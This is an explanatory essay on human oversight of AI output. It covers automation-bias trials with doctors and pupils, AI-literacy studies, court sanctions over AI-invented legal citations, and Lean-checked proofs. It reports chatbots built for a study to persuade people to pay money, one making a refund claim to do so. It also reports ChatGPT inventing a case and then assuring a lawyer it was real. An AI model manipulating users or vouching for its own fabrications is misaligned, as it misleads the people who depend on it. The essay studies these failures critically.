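Neither experiment with doctors shows the second part, that an explanation helps knowledgeable readers catch errors. The primary care physicians were no more accurate with the explanatory text than with the diagnosis alone, but most could not identify the diseases without help, so they had little knowledge to check it against. The radiologists had the knowledge, but they followed as many wrong diagnoses with step-by-step explanations as with plain answers.

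Other research on specialists is more encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that adding explanations to the same kind of AI advice raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) by 2.8 percentage points. The gain is modest, and we can't tell from the average whether the dermatologists rejected more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its right answers.

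Few researchers have measured safety directly. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* found 34 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions, and 23 of them reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety; two of those reported a positive effect and two a negative one.

Researchers could test the mechanism better by showing every reader the same right and wrong AI diagnoses and varying only the explanation. They would first measure how well each reader diagnoses such cases alone, then record how often the reader adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis, as well as whether the reader's final answer is right.

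Knowledge may also protect people less if they see the AI's answer before applying what they know. In half of the groups in the skin study, participants saw the AI's advice first, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Among physicians who read the text, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. This is weak evidence, because with 153 physicians spread over eight groups, the difference amounts to about four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

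Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis and did little when they came later. Both could be right, because a doctor who has already made up her mind is harder to mislead but also harder to correct. The better order therefore depends on whether she or the AI is more often wrong about that kind of case.

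The housing adviser could write down the notice period she expects before she opens the model's draft. If she knows the law on that type of tenancy, a different answer from the model will prompt her to look it up. Without that knowledge, her guess is of little use, even if she has had the kind of AI training that one trial gave to doctors.

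## Does training in AI help people catch its errors?

That trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. If general training in AI protects people against a model's mistakes, these doctors should have been protected.

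### Three planted errors in six cases

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three doctors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

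Physicians in the trial who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, according to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with flawed advice.

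These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group must have scored about 62 per cent on the flawed cases (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), a drop of 23 points. So the planted errors lowered scores considerably, but the same calculation suggests that the physicians still put the right diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the flawed cases.

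Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong advice induces automation bias even in physicians with AI training. The physicians in their study lost 14 points despite 20 hours of training, so the training didn't make them immune. The results can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost as many points or more.

The study also had no group without advice, so we don't know how the physicians would have done alone. Advice that was wrong half the time helped them if they would have scored 65 per cent without it, but harmed them if they would have scored 80. The 14-point gap combines automation bias, which is the effect of the bad advice, with the loss of good advice.

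Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a related objection in a reply to the trial. Wrong advice from a colleague also misleads doctors, so lower scores after wrong advice are not unique to AI. They argue that the aim should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the advice is.

This is a fair criticism, and a future trial could test it by presenting the same wrong advice to some doctors as a colleague's and to others as ChatGPT's. But calibrated trust is hard to apply to a single case. A physician who knew that exactly three of the six recommendations were wrong would have perfectly calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but she would still have to work out which three to reject.

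### A traffic light next to the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which the same team tried to give physicians that missing information. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

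The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group was also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to set realistic expectations. With each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average from three language models of different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Given that interval, the true benefit could be substantial or too small to matter much. If the cues made no difference on the three sound cases, the gain on the flawed ones would be about 15 points. We can't say that the cues recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, because the two trials used different physicians and different models.

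The trial tested both cues together, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, because participants couldn't use a figure for ChatGPT's usual accuracy to identify which recommendations the researchers had altered.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in a clinic. There is no particular reason for three other models to agree with a mistake that a person inserted into ChatGPT's advice, but models trained on similar text may make the same wrong diagnosis as ChatGPT, and the light could stay green. A trial that used ChatGPT's own errors would show how often this happens.

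Both groups had AI training, so the 7.6 points were in addition to any benefit from that training. The traffic light gives a second opinion on the specific case, which a course on language models can't provide.

### Pupils who rejected more of the right answers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a very small study that used a control group to test whether teaching helps. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text also explained that the model predicts the next token, described its limitations with real examples of its mistakes, and gave tips for using it.

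The pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each solution. They had no time limit.

| Text the pupils read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 |
| With workings, limits and tips | 63% | 49% | 14 |

The false acceptance rate (third column) was 7 points lower among pupils who had read the longer text, but the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points either way. A study of this size could easily have missed a useful reduction, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

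The other effect was statistically significant. Pupils who had read the longer text rejected 37 per cent of the right answers, compared with 19 per cent for pupils who had read only the introduction. Overall, the pupils with the longer text made the right decision about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for the other group. They seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

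One puzzle shows why knowing how ChatGPT works did not help the pupils much. In it, four girls are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, and certain pairs of their ages add up to a multiple of five. ChatGPT's solution gave one girl an age of 6, which was not on the list, and treated 26 and 22 as divisible by five. Twenty-one of the 36 pupils accepted the solution, although all of them could divide by five. A pupil who had never heard of tokens would have found the mistake by checking the solution against the question.

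Pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers rejected more of them, but the same was true of the right answers, so slowing people down may not help them tell the two apart. The longer text did not make pupils take more time.

Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Telling people to be sceptical seems less promising. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI system that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it.

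### Two hours of practice at school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French middle school that taught pupils aged about 13 to 15 how models work and fail, and what to do when an answer looks inadequate. The pupils discussed common problems in model outputs, then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised it or asked a further question if necessary.

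Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the information the model needed and three left out something important, but the pupils didn't know this. In an invented example, a problem might ask why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. A weak prompt might be "why is metal cold?", and the answer could be true without addressing the fact that both spoons are at the same temperature.

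The researchers compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a further question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The clearest change (third row) is that the workshop group asked further questions about twice as often. Their judgments of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on whether the prompt was good, as they should.

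The evidence that the workshop helped pupils tell weak prompts from good ones is less convincing. They accepted fewer weak prompts and almost as many good ones, a much better pattern than the Estonian pupils' general suspicion. However, the difference between the effects on weak and good prompts was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect on a combined measure of how well pupils distinguished them. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may mainly have helped pupils act on a problem once they noticed it.

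When pupils who had not taken the workshop replaced a good prompt suggested by the software, their answers scored about 4 points out of 20 lower than when they accepted one. There was no such drop among pupils who had taken the workshop.

The improvement in final scores was small, a difference of 1.09 out of 20. Each of the six answers received 0, 1 or 2 points, so this is about two thirds of one point over the whole test. GPT-4o did the marking, after the researchers compared its marks with those of human graders on a sample of about 10 per cent. The average pupil with a chatbot and two hours of training still got little more than half the marks.

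The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as ability in science. The test also took place only two days after the workshop, while the advice was fresh.

The housing adviser would be writing a weak prompt if she asked about notice periods without giving the type of tenancy. A workshop like this might teach her to notice the omission and ask again. She would not learn from it whether "two months" is the law, and Clerc and colleagues did not try to teach pupils to check facts in outside sources.

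### Playing the part of a language model

Some lessons aim to help people resist persuasion by chatbots. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player takes the role of a model in training. Players first pick the next token in a text and watch their error score go up or down. They then imitate sample answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable replies a reward system would score higher. These tasks correspond to the main stages in which developers train a real model.

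The researchers assigned 274 US adults either to play LLMimic or to watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without naming a specific cause, and one helped book a hotel while favoring certain "featured" hotels. The researchers counted a person as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a featured hotel.

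Players had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded than people who had watched the video. Odds are the number of people who were persuaded divided by the number who were not, so this is not the same as 42 per cent fewer people being persuaded. In the video group, 32.4 per cent agreed to pay the chatbot that asked for money without stating a purpose, which gives odds of 0.48 (32.4 to 67.6). If the game had the same effect in every scenario, it would have lowered those odds by 42 per cent to 0.28, which means about 22 per cent would have agreed to pay, or about 10 fewer people in 100.

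The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99. By the same calculation, the share who agreed to pay could be as low as 14 per cent or practically unchanged at 32. The payments were also hypothetical, although the researchers asked participants to treat them as real.

It is also unclear which part of the game helped players resist. The game included examples of manipulation, had players write persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how models use emotional appeals. The video had nothing comparable. Players may have resisted because the game had just taught them about persuasion, in which case the part about predicting tokens was unnecessary. Fan and colleagues accept that a more closely matched control group would help to separate the effects of the two lessons.

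The researchers tried to explain the effect but couldn't. Players rated their AI literacy higher than the video group did, 55 points to 51, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, and it didn't predict how easily people were persuaded either.

Persuasion became less successful in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, so the game seems to have made people more resistant in general. There were some signs that players also distinguished between the appeals. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43, compared with $61). These averages come from small groups, so the differences could be due to chance.

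Resisting a request is also easier than finding an error, because you can refuse to pay without knowing which of the chatbot's statements is false. One player who did pay explained, "The model says I can be refunded if it doesn't work out". That player had spent 15 minutes learning how models produce text, but still accepted the refund claim from the chatbot that was asking for the money.

The most selective effect of this kind comes from health education. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images with 592 Australian adults who had not been to university. Both reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions but did not change their intention to ask less risky ones. However, the result concerns only intentions, and it is about deciding whether to ask ChatGPT, not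 catching errors in its answers. That decision may be a sensible thing to teach people who couldn't check the answers.

### Do people who know less about AI like it more?

Lessons like these assume that knowledge makes people more careful. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides some support for this. Over seven studies, people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were usually keener to use AI. However, all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI rather than at those who knew less.

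People who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they tended to regard it as less capable and less ethical, and feared it more. Tully and colleagues argue that this is because AI seems magical to them. If an AI system can predict how funny a joke is, someone who doesn't know about pattern matching may conclude that it has a sense of humour, and be impressed. If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In their last study, the effect reversed for those tasks, and people who knew more were keener to use AI.

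In one of the studies, 401 people reported how often they had actually used five kinds of AI tool over the past six months, including image generators, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the data in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, separating writing assistants from the other four kinds. For the other tools, the estimated chance of never having used them rose from 50 per cent among people with very low scores to 82 per cent among those with very high scores. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27 to 35 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

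For writing assistants, the link between knowledge and use is statistically significant when the analysis controls for the factors that Tully and colleagues chose, but not when it controls for age, income and a few other factors. Inouzhe Valdes therefore claims only that the link is weaker and less stable than for the other tools.

Neither analysis provides much evidence about whether people catch errors. How often a person uses ChatGPT does not determine how carefully they check its answers. Seeing AI as magical would matter for oversight if it made people check less, but these studies measured how much people wanted to use AI or had used it, not how many wrong answers they accepted.

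### Confident users and their scores

The result that seems to count most against AI literacy comes from Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 246 people 20 LSAT logic questions and had them consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each. On average, participants got 13 questions right but thought they had got 16.5. The more highly people rated their technical understanding of AI, the more they overestimated their scores.

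A second study, which offered participants a bonus for estimating their scores accurately, found much the same. The 245 people who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions. But this study also included 207 people who worked without AI, and they overestimated theirs by 3.9. ChatGPT raised scores by more than three questions but left people about as overconfident as they usually are on this test.

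Self-rated AI literacy correlates only weakly with overestimating one's score (0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies). Based on the reported spread of the results, a person who rated their literacy one standard deviation above average would overestimate their score by less than one question out of 20 more than the average person would. Their actual score would be about the same as anyone else's.

General confidence, rather than AI literacy, could also explain this result, because both measures rely on people's ratings of their own ability. Someone who is generally confident will rate their understanding of AI highly and give a high estimate of their test score, whatever they know. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overrate their expertise. Their results show that people who think they understand AI are slightly more overconfident, but we can't conclude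 that understanding AI makes people overconfident.

Many participants did little that AI literacy could have improved. Based on participants' descriptions of how they had used ChatGPT, the researchers classed 59 per cent as relying heavily on it, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. On average, participants scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone.

### Ratings, tests and behaviour

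Researchers who write about "AI literacy" may have measured quite different things. To find out how AI-literate its adviser is, the housing charity could ask her whether she agrees with statements such as "I can judge whether an AI's answer is reliable". It could test her with factual questions, such as what a language model learns to predict. Or it could give her drafts that contain known errors and see which ones she sends out.

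| Study | How it measured literacy or related views | What the measure predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating (31 statements) | Slightly more overestimation of one's own score |
| Fan and colleagues | Self-rating (10 statements) | Nothing about who gave in to persuasion |
| Clerc and colleagues | Self-rating (24 statements, including attitudes and trust) | Nothing about behaviour or scores |
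| Tully and colleagues | Test (17 or 25 questions in most studies) | Less interest in using AI |

Self-ratings are easy to collect and can show whether pupils feel they have learned something, but in the French school their correlation with pupils' final scores was 0.01. The workshop changed what pupils did much more clearly than it changed their questionnaire answers, so a school that evaluated it with the questionnaire alone would have concluded that it had achieved very little.

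A questionnaire can rank people in the wrong order. Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university for *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*. The students who used AI most deliberately and critically scored lowest on the outcome scales. The questions on those scales were about what students had achieved with AI, so a student who chose to write her own essay had little chance of scoring well.

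Self-rated familiarity with AI is sometimes related to behaviour. Puppart and Aru cite a study of clinicians choosing treatments, in which those "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose what the AI recommended than those "extremely familiar" with it. But following AI advice less often is an improvement only if the advice is wrong, as the Estonian pupils showed.

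Knowledge tests avoid the problem of confidence, since overestimating one's own ability doesn't raise the score. But people don't always use what they know. Someone may know that models invent things and still accept an invented answer at the end of a long day. None of the four studies in the table compared people's scores on a knowledge test with the number of wrong answers they accepted, which would show whether such knowledge helps an overseer.

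The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, plans to add media and AI literacy to PISA, its large international test of 15-year-olds, in 2029. Pupils will work in a simulated environment with versions of the internet, social media and generative AI tools. The test is meant to measure how well they can use such tools and judge the credibility and quality of what they find, so the results should depend less on how highly pupils rate their own skills.

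PISA will allow comparisons between countries, but these won't show by themselves which lessons work, because countries differ in many other ways. The results will also come too late for people who oversee language models at work today, and the test won't cover housing law or medicine.

The charity could run its own small test much sooner. It could collect old drafts whose errors it knows, train half of its advisers first, and have all of them check the same drafts. By counting how many correct drafts and how many wrong ones each adviser accepted, the charity could tell whether the training had made them better at finding errors or only more suspicious. It could also let the advisers check some of the drafts with the statute open, and see whether that helped more than the course.

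## Checking the output itself: court citations and computer-checked proofs

An adviser who has the statute open can compare "two months" with the law without knowing how the model works. Lawyers can check much of a model's output in the same way, because courts publish their decisions. Some lawyers have still filed arguments that relied on nonexistent cases, and the judges recorded in detail what each person knew and had checked.

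### ChatGPT confirms its own invention

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Judge P. Kevin Castel describes what happened next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practiced for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and this was a federal case. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal decisions, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline, then asked for cases that supported the argument. ChatGPT supplied names, citations and excerpts. It made up one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and attributed it to three real judges.

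Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them. The court could not find several either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz put together excerpts written by ChatGPT, and LoDuca submitted them under oath. The two lawyers did not admit until 25 May that ChatGPT had made the cases up.

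At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. His first affidavit gave the impression that this answer had reassured him before he filed. In a later declaration he wrote that he had asked only in May, after Castel threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel held these conflicting accounts against him.

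Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real was a poor test, no matter when Schwartz did it, because the model wrote its assurance the same way it had written the case. Claude's account of carrying the one was likewise more generated text. A better test is to look up the citation, which takes about a minute. The citation for *Varghese* gives a volume and page of the printed law reports, and the case at that place is an unrelated one from a different court. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He told the judge he had assumed that ChatGPT was getting it from somewhere, perhaps from unpublished decisions. Like many Americans, he believed that a chatbot looks up its answers.

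Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. Because the court had raised the matter itself, he could punish only bad faith, and he wrote that sloppy research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith. He found bad faith because LoDuca had signed without any inquiry and Schwartz had said nothing about the cases he could not find.

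### Five missing cases about housing

The leading English judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), began with a dispute our housing adviser would recognise. A man asked the High Court to make a London council house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness application. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him, and Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, wrote the legal argument.

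Five of the cases Forey cited did not exist. One carried the citation number of a real case about whether a charity had to pay business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide accommodation during such a review, when under the Act a council "may" do so.

The council's solicitor wrote to the law centre to say he could not find the cases. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times but never received any. It then sent the council a reply she had drafted, which called the mistakes cosmetic. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, then referred the matter to a higher-level hearing on lawyers' conduct, led by Dame Victoria Sharp.

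Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later allowed that she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. She said the cases came from a list she had compiled from websites and since deleted on a colleague's advice. Sharp thought that either Forey had deliberately included fake cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, and that both would be contempt of court. The court still chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because Forey was so junior and partly because of open questions about how her chambers had supervised her. It referred her to her regulator.

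Everyone involved could establish that the five cases were fake, although nobody has established where they came from. Verifying an output means comparing it with something outside the model, such as a law report, and does not require explaining what produced it. The court needed to know the origin of the cases only to decide how badly Forey had behaved, and it got no coherent answer about where they came from.

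Sharp's court dealt with a second case at the same hearing, a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. A member of the court's staff checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. One of the invented decisions carried the name of the judge dealing with the application. The client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had used it without checking it.

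### The rule that lawyers' bodies drew

Sharp said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source before using them, and that the same applies when they rely on someone else's AI research. England has free sources for this, including the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' collection of judgments. A tax tribunal had earlier suggested that people could also reduce the risk by asking the tool not to answer when it was unsure. Sharp's court did not accept that this would materially reduce the risk, and it had good reason, because the suggestion relies on the model to identify its own errors.

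In the United States, the American Bar Association had reached a similar position in July 2024 with its Formal Opinion 512. The association's opinions are guidance, and each state decides what binds its own lawyers. Under Opinion 512, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do, but don't have to become experts. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. However, they must review the output, including its citations, and correct any mistakes before filing anything in court.

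The opinion therefore calls for lawyers to have some AI literacy and to check the output. Understanding how a model predicts tokens does not excuse a lawyer from looking up the cited cases.

Specialised legal tools retrieve real documents before they answer, but their output still needs checking. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Newer versions may well do better. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten separate questions would have an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer (1 − 0.83¹⁰), if the errors were independent.

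Courts have since made the duty more explicit. The same article mentions a 2026 change to one American state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delaware judge who ordered a party with a faulty filing to certify its use of generative AI. Signing a certificate makes it harder for someone to claim that they hadn't thought about checking, though it doesn't make the checking any easier.

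### Why the cases continue

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about filings with AI-invented content. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software, reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. On these figures, the list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since then.

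The list shows how often courts notice the problem. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it doesn't cover all fake citations, and that it includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. We also can't tell from it whether lawyers are becoming more careless, because nobody has a reliable count of filings written with AI. If that count has tripled, the share of those filings with invented cases could have fallen even though their number rose.

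Many of the people on the list aren't lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, found in October 2025 that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. They have no professional training and may not know where to look up a case. Sharp describes a woman who defended herself against a tax penalty by citing nine invented decisions. She asked how the tribunal could be confident that the tax authority's own cases were genuine. It could be confident because the authority had supplied the full judgments, which were also on free public websites that she had never heard of.

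By now, not knowing that AI is unreliable is a poor explanation for the lawyers' false citations. English regulators had been warning since 2023 that chatbots predict text and invent cases, and Forey told the court she knew AI was not a reliable source. Sharp's court concluded that guidance alone was not enough.

A November 2026 ruling in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, is an even clearer example. It involved Richard Rollo, a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led some of its training. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he used an AI search tool to draft and condense parts of a brief. The brief cited real cases, but some of the quotations and legal claims it attributed to them were false. When the other side objected, Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place.

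The judge ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She did not penalise his firm because it had a policy on checking AI output and had trained more than 200 employees, though the training had not kept the errors out of the brief. She also decided against sending Rollo on an AI ethics course because he had already taken several.

Rollo had asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, and he filed the brief without verifying them himself. In the other cases, LoDuca also relied on a colleague of more than 25 years, the law centre on its barrister, and the solicitor in the Qatari case on his own client. Each put forward work that they believed someone else had checked, or that they assumed needed no checking. This may be the best reason for placing the duty to check on the person who signs.

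The check also takes longer than it seems. Confirming that a case exists might take one minute, or 45 minutes for the 45 citations in the Qatari case. Reading each one to see whether it supports the argument might take 15 minutes, or more than 11 hours in all. A quick search would have caught *Varghese* but found no problem with any case in Rollo's brief. It would also have missed Forey's "requires", which she could have corrected only by reading the Act. A lawyer who uses AI to save a day's work has a reason to stop at the quick search.

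Penalties vary widely. In August 2026 the federal judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) let a lawyer off with a warning because he appreciated how serious his mistake was. That February, an Ohio judge found two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline (Mealey's, *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen*, 2026). A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and made the lawyer pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). That lawyer could have checked the filing against the trial record.

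Lawyers who admit their errors early tend to fare better, and Castel wrote that the record in *Mata* would have looked quite different if the lawyers had done so. Some make matters worse by giving a false account of what happened. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, when the errors came from his use of AI. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly broken his duty of candour. People, like models, can give convincing explanations that aren't faithful, but a court can question a lawyer under oath and compare the answers with the records.

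### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough that a computer can check the proof, so the check does not depend on anyone's diligence. A person or an AI system writes a formal statement of the theorem and then a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps.

In Lean, "n is even" means that n = k + k for some whole number k. A proof that the square of an even number is even must therefore supply such a number for n². Since n = 2k, we get n² = 4k² = 2k² + 2k², so the number is 2k². The kernel checks the algebra and accepts the proof. It would reject a proof that used k² instead, however persuasive the surrounding comments were.

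The kernel checks every finished proof, so correctness depends little on whether anyone can follow how an AI system found the proof or whether the software that helped write it has bugs. The kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and other people can write their own versions to cross-check it. Lean lets authors leave gaps to fill in later or add their own axioms, but it can also list every gap and axiom on which a finished theorem depends.

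Lean's kernel can check a proof from start to finish, much as a person can trace the route through Fok and Weld's maze. If the kernel rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true.

In November 2026, computer-checked proofs settled a question that had been open since the late 1970s, whether two classes of calculation called VP and VNP are different. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that they are different, each with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

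The result concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent, which has a plus sign in place of the minus, is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a table with 20 rows, each definition adds or subtracts about 2.4 quintillion products. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut: no method using only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps below a fixed power of the table's size.

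Lance Fortnow, who works on such questions, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in his post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Mathematicians could accept the result without an attribution graph of either model and without deciding whether to trust Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. For the counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines subtraction so that it stops at zero, so it will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every counting number n. The proof is sound, but someone who read the minus sign in the usual way would think Lean had proved that 3 − 4 = 0 in ordinary arithmetic.

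Such a mismatch could be much harder to spot in a major theorem. A formal version of the result about permanents has to define what counts as a step. If the definition allowed addition and multiplication but accidentally left out negative numbers, the statement would be far easier to prove, and mathematicians proved that weaker version in the early 1980s. An expert therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses. This is still far less work than checking the proof, because the definitions are usually much shorter.

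Checking that a proof's definitions capture the intended meaning is harder in physics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades, and OpenAI's system proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The kernel can confirm that the proof matches the definitions in the file, but people who know the physics must judge whether those definitions describe the theory that physicists mean.

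A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work on which it rests. Lean can list the earlier results that a proof uses, but it doesn't record who first had an idea or whether the model took it from a paper in its training data. To assign credit, someone has to find out where the ideas came from, even though the proof is correct. The court in Forey's case had a similar need when it tried to decide what she deserved.

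### Correct work that nobody understands

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) that correctness is the wrong target. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

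Solving a famous problem has been a good proxy for progress in mathematics because mathematicians usually had to develop new ideas to do it, which they could then teach and apply elsewhere. If a machine solves the problem with a proof that nobody has understood, the solution is no longer good evidence of that progress.

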